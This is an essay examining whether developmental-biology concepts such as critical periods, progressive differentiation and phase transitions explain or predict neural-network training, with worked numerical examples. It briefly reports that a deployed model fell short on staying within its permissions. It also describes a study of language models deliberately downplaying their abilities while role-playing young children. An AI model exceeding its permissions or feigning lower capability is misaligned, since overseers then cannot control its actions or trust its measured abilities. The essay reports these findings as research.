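In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. Longer pre-training had improved the model before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

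Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a network's abilities more sensitive to changes in its weights. Adding random noise to the weights also did more harm to models with longer pre-training, so the problem is not limited to unsuitable fine-tuning data. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.40 and a curvature of 10 in the direction fine-tuning moves its weights, while longer training gives a loss of 2.35 and a curvature of 40. Moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by half the curvature times 0.01, so the losses become 2.45 and 2.55, and the longer-trained model is now worse. After a move of only 0.05, the losses are about 2.41 and 2.40, and the longer-trained model is still better. Gentler fine-tuning can therefore postpone the problem, but it may also teach the model less.

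Springer and colleagues found that the older model changes too easily in the wrong respects, so it would be misleading to call it set in its ways. That phrase also implies that the amount of training is the cause, and work on quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, gives reason for caution about that. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization does more harm to models trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2025) examined models with up to 32 billion weights and attributed much of the harm to the decay of the learning rate, largely independently of the amount of data. Quantization and fine-tuning disturb the weights differently, so this doesn't refute Springer and colleagues, but it shows that what looks like aging can result from how engineers changed the learning rate.

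### Defining a normal course of training

Embryologists can identify a late or abnormal embryo without waiting for it to become an adult. In 1951, Viktor Hamburger and Howard Hamilton divided chick development into 46 stages, using visible features such as the number of tissue blocks along the embryo's back. They didn't use hours of incubation because embryos incubated for the same time can differ considerably in how developed they are. A chick embryo is late if it reaches a stage after others kept under the same conditions.

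Researchers could make a similar table for networks from reference runs. Suppose ten runs with different seeds form the induction circuit at step 12,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 800 steps, and an eleventh run forms it at step 15,000, almost four standard deviations late. If the eleventh run's learning rate was 20 percent lower, smaller steps might explain the whole delay, since 12,000 divided by 0.8 is 15,000. The circuit might even have formed at the same loss as in the other runs. "Delayed" has a clear meaning only after researchers choose the reference runs and decide whether to measure time in steps, tokens or loss.

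It is harder to establish that a network's development has been arrested, because grokking shows that a missing ability can appear long after improvement seems to have stopped. Researchers can say that a circuit did not form within 50,000 steps. To show that the network can no longer form that circuit, they would need to keep training the network and compare it with a new one trained on the same data, as Dohare and colleagues did with their image classifier.

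Even in biology, whether development has stopped early depends on what the animal is compared with. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, normally keeps its gills and reproduces without the metamorphosis that most salamanders undergo. Its development has stopped early compared with theirs, but it is a normal adult by the standard of its own parents. Biologists can take that second standard from the animal's lineage, whereas engineers have to choose one for a network.

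According to Origo, Saachi Jain of OpenAI explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reached the required level in staying within its permissions, and that some safety measures had worsened again after improving in GPT-6 Astra. The first problem is a shortfall against a requirement, and the second is a decline from an earlier model. Either can justify withholding a product, but neither shows that its training went abnormally, because a model could develop exactly as others trained the same way do and still be unsafe.

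Finding a normal course of training for a model of that size would require repeated runs, which are very expensive. Smaller models are a cheaper reference if they pass through the same stages. Michaelov and colleagues found regular phases in models of many sizes, which supports using small models to judge when large ones learn common word patterns. Their finding doesn't establish that the models' circuits form in the same order, which a safety team looking for an abnormal circuit would need to know.

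## Critical periods, a developmental prediction put to the test

Biologists also learn what normal development requires by disturbing it at different times. If networks have critical periods, depriving them of normal experience during one should leave them worse no matter how much normal experience follows, while the same deprivation at another time should not.

### What opens and closes the window in animals

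In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of young kittens and reopened it weeks or months later. The eye was healthy, but the kittens could barely see with it. According to *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity*, signals from the two eyes compete where they first meet on the same neurons in the visual cortex. While one eye is closed, the cortex responds less to that eye and more to the open one. Children with an uncorrected cataract can lose vision in a similar way, and surgery may come too late to restore it. The review *Autism* notes that the same problem does much less harm, or none, when it begins in adulthood.

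In mice, the critical period begins about 20 days after birth, and *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction* puts its peak at day 28 and its end between days 35 and 40. It begins when a class of inhibitory neurons matures. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that benzodiazepines, which strengthen inhibitory signals, can start it early, and that deleting a gene needed to make the inhibitory transmitter GABA can delay it permanently.

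The critical period closes as molecular "brakes" appear. Some of these are perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar that form around neurons and limit the growth of new connections. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* reports that dissolving the nets with an enzyme reopened the critical period in adult rats. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* describes several other brakes, and lifting them can also make the adult cortex respond to the closure of one eye. The adult cortex therefore keeps much of its ability to change, but the brakes suppress it.

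Competition between the eyes explains how a closed eye loses cortical territory, and brakes on plasticity help explain why it cannot easily regain that territory. An artificial network could have similar competition without anything like those brakes.

### Blurred images in place of cataracts

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a cataract by blurring a network's training images. They shrank each CIFAR-10 photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and then enlarged it again. They trained each network on only blurred images for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the data) and then on sharp images for 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of normal training.

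If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower. In the worst case, the network made three times as many errors as one never trained on blurred images. The team also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while a normal network would still be improving quickly, and little or none when it began late in training.

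By contrast, networks first trained on upside-down pictures or swapped class labels soon recovered once training became normal. Replacing the pictures with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail. After a long period of blur, the first layer kept detecting only smooth patterns.

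These differences resemble findings in animals. Adult humans can adapt to goggles that turn the world upside down, and raising animals in the dark can prolong their critical period. The curves match more loosely, because the team compared a network's accuracy at naming objects with a kitten's ability to see fine stripes, and rescaled the curves to fit the same plot.

To explain the window, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of the weights, which tells how much small changes in the weights alter the network's predictions. They used its total over all weights,

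tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for picture x, and the labels come from the network's own predictions. This total rose early in training and then fell, although accuracy kept improving. The harm from a 40-epoch blur rose and fell at about the same time. The team concluded that a network first forms strong connections and then loses the ability to rearrange them.

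The match is suggestive, but two curves that each rise and fall once are easy to match, and the fit had three adjustable constants. Fisher information may also have fallen simply because the network became more confident. For example, if a network has one weight w and gives the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at w = 0 to 0.045 at w = 3. The individual layers provide better evidence. A normally trained network relied mainly on its middle layers, while one trained on blurred images relied on later ones. This shift to later layers partly reversed if the blur ended early, but hardly changed if it ended late.

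### Whether a falling learning rate closes the window

In the main experiment, the learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3 percent per epoch, including during the blur. A network that saw blurred images for 100 epochs therefore began its normal training at a rate of 0.0024. Its steps might have been too small to repair the damage.

An example with a single weight w shows how large this effect could be. The weight starts at 0 and takes one step per epoch on the loss ½(w − t)², where the target t is 0 during the deficit and 1 afterwards. Without a deficit, 160 epochs on the team's learning-rate schedule bring w to 0.81. After a 100-epoch deficit, 160 normal epochs bring it only to 0.08. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, w reaches 0.80 in both cases.

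The learning-rate schedule can also explain why a short deficit does the most harm when it starts partway through training. If the loss is four times as steep and training continues until the rate is close to zero, a 40-epoch deficit leaves the weight about 0.13 short of its target when it starts at epoch 0, 0.43 short at epoch 44, and 0.05 short at epoch 150. An early deficit leaves time for large corrective steps, and a late one moves the weight very little. So a falling learning rate can produce both of the team's main curves in a model with only one weight and no biological mechanism.

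A falling learning rate is not the whole explanation. When Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate of 0.001, the window lasted longer, but the trend was similar. They also found a critical period in a network that learned handwritten digits at a constant rate of 0.005. And a falling rate does not explain why upside-down pictures did no lasting harm, since those networks had to recover with the same small steps.

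But 0.001 is a low rate, which the falling schedule reaches only after about 128 epochs. The constant-rate experiment shows that a window can close without a falling rate, but it doesn't rule out that larger steps could reopen it. Pawlak (2025) tested this in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* by repeating the blur experiment with an 18-layer network, using strong pixelation as the blur. He found a similar loss of accuracy, but returning the learning rate to its initial 0.1 when the sharp pictures began almost eliminated it. In general, higher restarting rates gave better final results, and restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs gave a worse result than leaving the schedule alone.

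Pawlak also replaced the blurred pictures with 1,000 sharp ones, 2 percent of the training set. Long training on this small set harmed the final network even more than blur did, and resetting the learning rate removed the harm entirely. The pictures were normal but too few, so the damage seems to reflect a more general difficulty in moving away from an early solution. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) also found that pre-training on data from the same source can make a network generalize worse.

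A high learning rate might repair the network, or it might erase what the network has learned. To find out, researchers could compare a blurred network after the reset with a new one trained at the same rate. If both take equally long to reach normal accuracy, the reset has probably just restarted training. The enzyme that dissolves perineuronal nets makes an adult's cortex more changeable without wiping out vision, so a reset that erased everything would be a poor match for the enzyme's effect.

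### Two pathways in competition

The blurred network had only one stream of input, whereas the kittens it was compared with had one eye closed and one open. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, therefore gave a network two "eyes". Its first layers processed the left and right halves of each picture separately, and later layers combined them. When they blurred the right half for long enough early in training, the units in the last layer still depended almost entirely on the left half after 180 more epochs with both halves sharp. Accuracy fell less dramatically because the network could do much of the task with one half.

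The same team tested a transformer that recognized actions from two frames of a video. Early training on pairs of frames from unrelated videos lowered its final accuracy by up to 20 percent. The effect disappeared when the network learned to reconstruct missing parts of the frames before it learned to name the actions. Changing the training objective can therefore remove a critical period.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest network with a critical period. Their network has two pathways, A and B. Each is a chain of layers that only multiply and add, and the network's output is the sum of the two pathways' outputs.

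Consider one feature of the data, which the network must learn with a total strength of 1. Let k_A and k_B be the strengths that the two pathways contribute. If each pathway has D layers and its weights for this feature are all equal, then gradient descent with small steps changes k_A at the rate

dk_A/dt = D · k_A^(2 − 2/D) · (1 − k_A − k_B)

and k_B by the same formula with A and B exchanged. The last factor is the remaining error, which both pathways share. The factor before it depends only on the pathway's own strength. When D is 1, this factor is constant, so both pathways grow equally fast. In deeper networks, it is larger for the stronger pathway, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layers. An early lead therefore helps a pathway grow.

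Suppose a short interruption of B leaves A at 0.04 and B at 0.01. The formula then gives these final strengths:

| Layers in each pathway | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Once the two strengths add up to 1, the error is zero and neither pathway changes further. The weaker pathway stays weak because the stronger one already supplies the rest of the total. If both pathways had reached 0.5 before the interruption, stopping B's learning would have made no difference.

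Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with four layers per pathway and a constant learning rate of 0.01. They stopped B's learning for 150 epochs at different points in training. When they did this at the start, A learned all the features. At epoch 400, only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, shifted to A. At epoch 750, the interruption had almost no effect. Networks with nonlinear units behaved similarly.

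They also reproduced a 1972 experiment in which Ray Guillery closed one eye of young kittens and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye kept its connections only in the part of the visual system that the damaged area would have served. In the simulation, the team stopped B's learning while making one feature unavailable to A. B later learned that feature and no others. This is good evidence that competition works similarly in both systems, since the closed eye and B each succeeded only where their competitor was missing.

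The model is less convincing about why the window closes. During the interruption, B stopped learning but kept contributing its usual output. A closed eye provides no useful picture, so its contribution should disappear. If B's input vanished after each pathway had reached 0.5, the resulting error would make A grow to 1. When B returned, the total would be 1.5, and both would shrink, with A settling at about 0.67 and B at about 0.33 in a two-layer network. A long late closure would therefore still cause a lasting shift, though a smaller one than an early closure. Late interruptions were nearly harmless in the model partly because of how the team defined the deficit.

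The damage is also easier to undo than in an animal. B stays weak only while A compensates for it, so switching A off would bring back the error and B would start to learn again. Doctors do something similar when they patch a child's stronger eye, but patching generally works better in young children than in adults. In the linear model, the length of time B had been weak would make no difference.

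The overall output of the two-pathway network was always correct, so Kleinman and colleagues used another task to study lasting errors. They trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table built from ten patterns, then of a second table built from five. When the networks were given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, long training on the first table made three-layer networks worse at completing the second but did not affect one-layer networks. The harm disappeared when 3,000 or 4,000 entries were given. So this kind of critical period depends on having little data as well as on depth.

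Kleinman and colleagues argue that critical periods may be fundamental to deep learning systems and need no biochemistry. Their model supports this claim for competition between inputs. But in rats, an enzyme can restore plasticity without undoing years of experience, so biochemistry clearly contributes to critical periods in real brains.

### Second languages

Language offers a different test, because people learn a second language less well if they start after childhood. Adults who stop hearing their first language rarely forget it, whereas young children can lose it almost completely. One study found that adults who had been adopted from Korea into French families as children, some as late as age eight, no longer recognized Korean.

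Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in two transformers, GPT-2 with 137 million weights and RoBERTa with 125 million. The models were trained on English and either German or Finnish, with either language of the pair as the first. Some were trained on both languages from the start, and others began the second only after finishing the first. The main experiments used about 600 million tokens of each language and six passes through the data.

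Neither human effect appeared in the models. Those that began English late learned it at least as well as those that had seen both languages from the start, and usually slightly better. When training on the first language stopped, the models quickly forgot almost all of it. This happened even after 48 passes through the first-language data, although the team ran each condition only once. Continued exposure to the first language prevented the forgetting, but adult humans retain their first language without it.

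Part of the late learners' advantage may come from forgetting, because by the end they only had to predict English, while the early bilinguals had to keep predicting both languages well. The models were also weaker than human speakers. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 75 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent agreement for people and 50 percent for guessing.

The team then reduced plasticity using elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that were important for the first language, as measured by Fisher information. The models kept more of their first language and learned English less well, as humans do. Suppose a model has a single weight w, the first language is best served by w = 1, the second language has the loss w², and the penalty is λ(w − 1)². Training on the second language then ends at w = λ/(1 + λ). With λ =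 0, the first language is lost completely, and with λ = 9, w stays at 0.9 and the second language is hardly learned. The two human effects appear together because a larger λ preserves more of the first language and allows less learning of the second. Constantinescu and colleagues chose λ so that the models ended up about equally good at both.

They conclude that learning alone does not inevitably produce a critical period, and that their results are only weak evidence for an inborn one in humans. They acknowledge that the first conclusion needs qualifying, because they restarted the learning rate when the second language began, as engineers usually do in fine-tuning. The best-known result against critical periods therefore used a schedule that makes later learning easier. In the original blur experiment, the best-known result in favour of critical periods, the rate kept falling, which makes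 later learning harder. Repeating the language experiment without the restart would show how much the schedule matters.

The two results also do not strictly contradict each other. A first language is useful preparation for a second, and in some respects even Java code helped, but blurring images removes information the network will later need. A closer counterpart to blur would be training on text without word order, then on normal text.

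### Larger models and a looser meaning

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question for larger language models. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, extended the second-language experiment with a much smaller model of about 7 million weights. They trained it on 2,490 sentences per language and found that the penalty on changing important weights had almost no effect on its internal representations. But they ran each condition only once and did not vary when the second language began, so they say the study does not test for a critical period.

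To show a critical period in a larger model, and not just an effect of data order, researchers would need to apply the same disturbance at different times in training and find that only some of those times led to lasting harm. No published experiment seems to have done this with a language model of several billion weights.

Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) follows earlier work on Pythia in calling steps 10,000 to 100,000 the "critical learning phase", because most benchmark gains occur then. Such a phase can be found without withholding anything from the model. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) applies "critical learning periods" to early epochs that determine whether various training methods succeed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* states that critical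 periods in language models mirror human language development, with early training crucial for basic patterns and later training for grammar and then meaning. This order of learning doesn't show that a model would be unable to learn grammar later.

### A shared cause or a shared name

The original idea of a critical period does well on the four questions for telling a prediction from a new name. It led Achille and colleagues to an experiment that apparently nobody had tried, and the networks could easily have recovered, which would have contradicted the prediction. They also tested some explanations that use no biology, and Pawlak later found that one of them, the learning rate, mattered more than the first controls suggested. When the prediction failed for second languages, Constantinescu and colleagues reported the failure and did not redefine the term. Looser uses of the term do worse,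 since almost any model has some period in which it improves most.

The developmental prediction can be useful even if critical periods in animals and networks have different causes. The main argument for a shared cause is that inputs compete in both. In kittens and two-pathway networks, an input that falls behind early can be displaced by another, but it keeps its place if the competitor is missing. This similarity follows from how connections strengthen with use.

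Evidence on how critical periods close suggests a difference between brains and networks. In animals, molecular brakes help close the critical period, and drugs can shift its timing. In networks, the damage depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and the training objective, and engineers can largely remove it by changing one of these. Most plausibly, brains and networks share a cause of the damage, but "closing" describes a different process in each.

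Patching the stronger input at different times could test this. Researchers could train several two-pathway networks at the same constant learning rate, blur one pathway's input early, and then give both pathways sharp images. They would switch off the stronger pathway for a fixed number of epochs, soon after the blur in some networks and much later in others, and measure how well the weaker pathway performs alone. If it recovers equally well at any time, competition explains the damage and the network has no separate mechanism that closes the critical period. If late patching fails, continued training has somehow made the weaker pathway less able to learn.

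To run the matching experiment in animals, researchers would close one eye early, reopen it, and later patch the other, with and without the enzyme that dissolves perineuronal nets. If late patching works only with the enzyme, the brakes explain why the animal differs from a network that recovers at any time. If late patching fails both in the networks and in animals given the enzyme, the case that their critical periods close for a shared reason becomes much stronger, provided researchers can rule out other brakes that the enzyme leaves in place.

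## Which other developmental terms predicted something and which only renamed it

Most other borrowed terms have led to fewer predictions than "critical period" has, and in some cases the original study measured something different from what later accounts describe.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Young children learn broad distinctions before fine ones, a pattern called progressive differentiation. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed why a deep linear network learns in the same order.

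Suppose a network must list the properties of a canary, a robin, a salmon, an oak, a pine and a rose. The three animals share five properties, such as moving, and the three plants share five others. Each item also has one property of its own, such as singing. The task divides into separate patterns, called modes, each with a strength s that is larger when the pattern links more items to more properties. The mode that links the three animals to their shared properties has a strength of √(3 × 5 + 1) = 4, while the mode that separates the canary from the robin has a strength of 1.

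If the network has one hidden layer, the amount a that it has learned of a mode is the product of two weights. When the weights start out small and equal, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. Learning is slow while a is close to zero, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. To get from a small value ε to within ε of s takes a time of about

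t = (1/s) × ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the strong mode is half learned after about 150 steps and the weak one after about 460. The ratio of these times is 3.1, and it approaches 4, the ratio of the strengths, as ε shrinks. The order depends on depth as well as the data. Without a hidden layer, the rate is s − a, and both modes are half learned after about 69 steps.

As an account of children, the derivation mostly explains what psychologists had already observed. It is more informative where it departs from the rule that broad distinctions come first. Suppose the plants share only one property and each animal has nine of its own. The mode for plants then has a strength of √(3 × 1 + 1) = 2, while the mode that separates the canary from the robin has a strength of 3, so the network will tell the two birds apart before it learns what plants have in common. Psychologists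 could teach children about invented animals and plants with properties like these, and the children might well learn in a different order.

Progressive differentiation does better on the four questions than any other term in this group. Networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, and cells in an embryo likewise commit to a broad type before a narrow one. But the derivation of this pattern in networks uses only layers, gradients and data, and nothing from embryology. Cao and colleagues also found learning rules that brought a network to zero error without producing the pattern.

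### Stages and phase transitions

The same equation shows why a bend in a loss curve is weak evidence that a network has changed its method. If a starts at 0.01, with s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 0.07 after 100 steps, 0.36 after 200, 0.80 after 300 and 0.97 after 400. The loss, ½(1 − a)², hardly moves at first, then drops steeply and levels off. The same two weights do the same job throughout, though someone who saw only this curve might conclude that the network had discovered something new around step 200.

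One alignment researcher has complained that people use "phase transition" both for an S-shaped loss curve and for a claim about mechanism that needs further evidence. The researcher suspects the induction circuit's curve has an ordinary cause. The circuit needs heads in two layers, and the heads in each layer aren't much use until those in the other work, so both learn slowly at first and then quickly, like the two weights above.

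Supporters of developmental interpretability have replied with two stricter meanings of "transition". In the first, the weights move from near one critical point of the loss to near another. In the second, a Bayesian learner's preferred solution changes abruptly as the amount of data grows. But the two-weight network satisfies the first meaning, because it starts near a critical point where both weights are zero. So even a transition in this stricter sense need not involve a new mechanism.

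Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition that doesn't appear in the loss. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and examined the text it produced at successive checkpoints. Several statistics changed at around step 250. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell. Correct words also became more evenly spread through the text.

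Hong and Hong measured evenness by cutting the text into windows of 21 words, counting the correct words in each window, and dividing the variance of these counts by their mean. The ratio is 1 for rare, independent events, and they interpret a lower value as hidden order. But if each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the mean is 21p, the variance is 21p(1 − p), and the ratio is 1 − p. For misspelled words, the ratio is p. If p rises gradually from 0.05 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.9 for misspelled words. Better spelling is therefore enough to produce the "dispersion flip" that Hong and Hong treat as the mark of the transition.

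They also saw the ratio for correct words return briefly towards 1 before it settled at a low value, which a steady rise in p does not explain. Perhaps p fell for a while as the model began to attempt longer words and misspelled them. The peak in misspelled words at about the same time fits that explanation. The model's output changed from fragments to words in all five seeds, but the measurements all come from generated text, so they cannot show that anything inside the network was reorganized.

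For that, researchers have to intervene in the network at different checkpoints. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, did this with seven language models at eight checkpoints each. They split a layer's activity into components, suppressed some of them, and let the model continue with the rest. They typically kept 73 percent of the components when choosing them to reproduce the layer's activity, but only 6.6 percent when choosing them to preserve the model's predictions, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

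Much of a layer's activity can change from one checkpoint to the next with little effect on the predictions. To show that a mechanism has changed, researchers need an experiment in which removing part of the network does little harm before the supposed stage boundary and a lot of harm after it. Hoogland and colleagues came closer to this standard than most with their five stages, because they looked inside the network and found particular attention heads starting to work together.

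### Models that imitate children

The "growth spurt" in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* came from prompts, not from training. It goes back to *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), in which Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested whether a model can act less capable than it is. In 1,296 simulated conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 played children aged one to six talking to a parent. The replies became longer and more complex between the simulated ages of one and two, then levelled off.

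The curve is only partly right even as an imitation. Milička and colleagues cite research in which children's average utterance grows from between one and two morphemes (units of meaning such as "dog" or the plural "-s") at age one to about four morphemes at age four. Children's language keeps growing past the age at which the models' replies stopped getting more complex. GPT-4 also usually passed one test of whether a child understands other people's false beliefs, even when playing a one-year-old. Most children begin to pass this test at around four.

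The best evidence that the models imitate children comes from prompts that contained about 100 lines of a real child's conversation but did not mention the child's age. The replies were still more complex when the child was older, though the effect was weaker than with other prompts. The experiment could have refuted the original claim that the models can pick up a child's level from context, but evidently they can. The name "growth spurt" came later and led to no prediction about training.

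The same review describes a "babbling phase" early in training, when models produce random tokens. Babies hear their babbling and can adjust it, but a network in pre-training does not learn from its own output. That output is random because the network has learned almost nothing yet, and calling it "babbling" adds nothing to this explanation.

### Models compared with developing brains

The review also states that checkpoints of language models mature as children's brains do. It cites *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025), which compared untrained models with the same models fully trained and used no intermediate checkpoints.

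The team played an audiobook of *The Little Prince* to 46 people aged 2 to 46 who had electrodes in their brains because of severe epilepsy. Signals related to speech sounds did not differ significantly between age groups, but signals related to whole words were weaker in children under six. The team then tested how well the recordings matched the internal activity of wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on speech, and Llama 3.1, a model trained on text. For Llama 3.1, training improved the match more in the two older groups than in the youngest (p = 0.02 for ages 6 to 11 and p = 0.04 for ages 12 and over). For wav2vec 2.0, the match did not clearly vary with age.

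Evanson and colleagues conclude that training partly captures how language develops in the brain, but their other results suggest a simpler explanation. Features that linguists define by hand, such as how common a word is and whether it is a noun, involve no training, yet they also matched the older groups better. If word-level signals are easier to detect in older brains, any model that has learned about words will gain more there. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, a 2022 comparison of language models, also reports that training brings several kinds of model closer to brain activity, most of all transformers, so some improvement was to be expected.

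Training improved the match with the youngest children too. If training retraced childhood, a partly trained model should match toddlers better than the finished one. Researchers could test this by finding the checkpoint that best matches each age group. If the best checkpoint came earlier for younger children, that would support the maturation claim. If the final checkpoint were best at every age, training would only be making the model a better match for anyone who understands language.

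### The order in which models learn language

*Language acquisition* (2023), one of two studies that followed models through training, compared the order in which language models learn grammatical skills with the behaviour of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. The models learned the skills in a consistent order and shared some, but not all, of the children's stages. This is a better test of a developmental idea because the two orders could have differed, and partly did. But the overlap can be explained without biology. Simple sentences are more common than complex ones in both what children hear and what models read, and common patterns are usually learned first. Training a model on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences would show how much of the order comes from frequency.

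Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues conclude in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) that models master the forms of words before their meanings. They tested checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models with about 30 short prompts, checking, for example, whether a model prefers "I love books" to "I love book". In the Pythia models, the preference for correct forms began to grow before 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. To measure meaning, they compared the vector that represents a word at each checkpoint with its vector at the final one. The similarity between the two began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion.

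These two measures are hard to compare because one scores the model against English grammar and the other scores it against its own final state. A vector can keep moving after it has become useful. Suppose the vectors for "robin" and "canary" are 20 degrees apart, and both then turn by 60 degrees in the same direction within the same plane. The relation between the words has not changed, since the vectors are still 20 degrees apart, but each vector now has a similarity of only 0.5 to its earlier position. The comparison would be fairer if the team also tested meaning with right and wrong answers, such as whether a model prefers "A robin is a bird" to "A robin is a fish".

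If the result holds up, it would also count against a close match with children. Infants understand many common nouns at six to nine months, long before they produce plural endings.

### The body plan and the spacing fin

Wang and colleagues use "body plan" for a layout of tokens that recurred across four seeds. The networks' shared architecture and text already explain that recurrence. The spacing fin is more interesting because nobody had described that structure before. The question is whether embryology helped the team find it.

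The best argument that the term predicted something is the team's method. They followed the shape of the whole collection of tokens through training, much as an embryologist would follow an embryo. Someone looking for a particular circuit might never have noticed a few thousand blank-space tokens separating from the rest.

The comparison with embryos did not lead anyone to expect a fin or a network that counts spaces. The fin appeared because the measurements differed between spaces and UMAP plotted the difference. Gordon and colleagues later used the same kind of measurement to find groups of tokens in larger models, without needing to look for a body. The results depend on the measurements and would stand without the embryology, so the idea of a body plan was useful mainly as inspiration.

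### Changed timing and the developmental hourglass

Two further ideas from embryology could lead to sharper predictions. One is heterochrony, an evolutionary change in the timing or speed of development relative to an ancestor, of which the axolotl is the standard example. If the same holds for networks, changing when one event happens during training should change the finished model, because other structures would then form around it in a different order.

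*Patterning* found that extra weight on repeated patterns made induction heads form earlier, so researchers could use this weight to test whether the timing matters. They could give repeated patterns extra weight early in training and less than usual later, keeping the total over the run unchanged, and then compare the finished model with an ordinary one at equal loss. If the two handle unfamiliar text differently or use different circuits, the change in timing had lasting effects. A control run would need to shift the weight of an unrelated pattern in the same way, in case any early change in the data has such effects.

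The other idea is the developmental hourglass. Embryos of related animals often look most alike partway through development and differ more before and after. Networks trained on different texts might show the same pattern for a simple reason. Their random starting weights give them unrelated predictions, then they all learn which words are common, and then each learns the patterns specific to its own text. Finding that the networks are most alike midway through training would therefore not be evidence for the comparison with embryos.

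Biologists have a more specific explanation of the narrow middle, which is that developing organs depend on one another so much at that point that most changes are fatal. Applied to training, this explanation predicts that damage does the most lasting harm when networks resemble one another most, which the dull explanation doesn't predict. Researchers could test this by adding noise to networks at several checkpoints, with the same immediate rise in loss each time, and then training each for the same number of further steps at a constant learning rate. If the results match, the hourglass has predicted something about training, but if the lasting harm is the same at every checkpoint, development and training share only the hourglass shape.

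### The terms compared

| Term | Claim derived from it | Test | Result | Explanation without biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical period | A temporary deficit does lasting harm only at certain times | Blurred images at different points in training | Lasting harm in image networks, mostly reversible with a higher learning rate | Falling learning rate; competition between inputs |
| Progressive differentiation | Networks learn stronger patterns first, in a time of roughly 1/s | Derivation, and simulations with several learning rules | Holds for gradient descent and some other rules | Gradients in networks with several layers |
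| Stage or phase transition | The network's mechanism changes at a boundary | Comparison of λ with the work of attention heads | Changes in four of five stages; cause unknown | Parts that need each other learn slowly, then quickly |
| Morphogen | A small change in data at the right time redirects a structure | Changes to the data from the start of training | Structures changed; the experiments did not vary timing | The new data change the gradient |
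| Growth spurt | None about training | Prompts to imitate children | More complex replies from age one to two | Models imitate descriptions and examples of children |
| Maturation | Later checkpoints match older brains better | Untrained and fully trained models only | Training helped more for people over five with one of two models | Clearer word-level signals in older brains |
| Body plan | An early layout guides what forms later | Comparison of four seeds, which does not test the claim | The layout recurred | Shared architecture, text and method of measurement |
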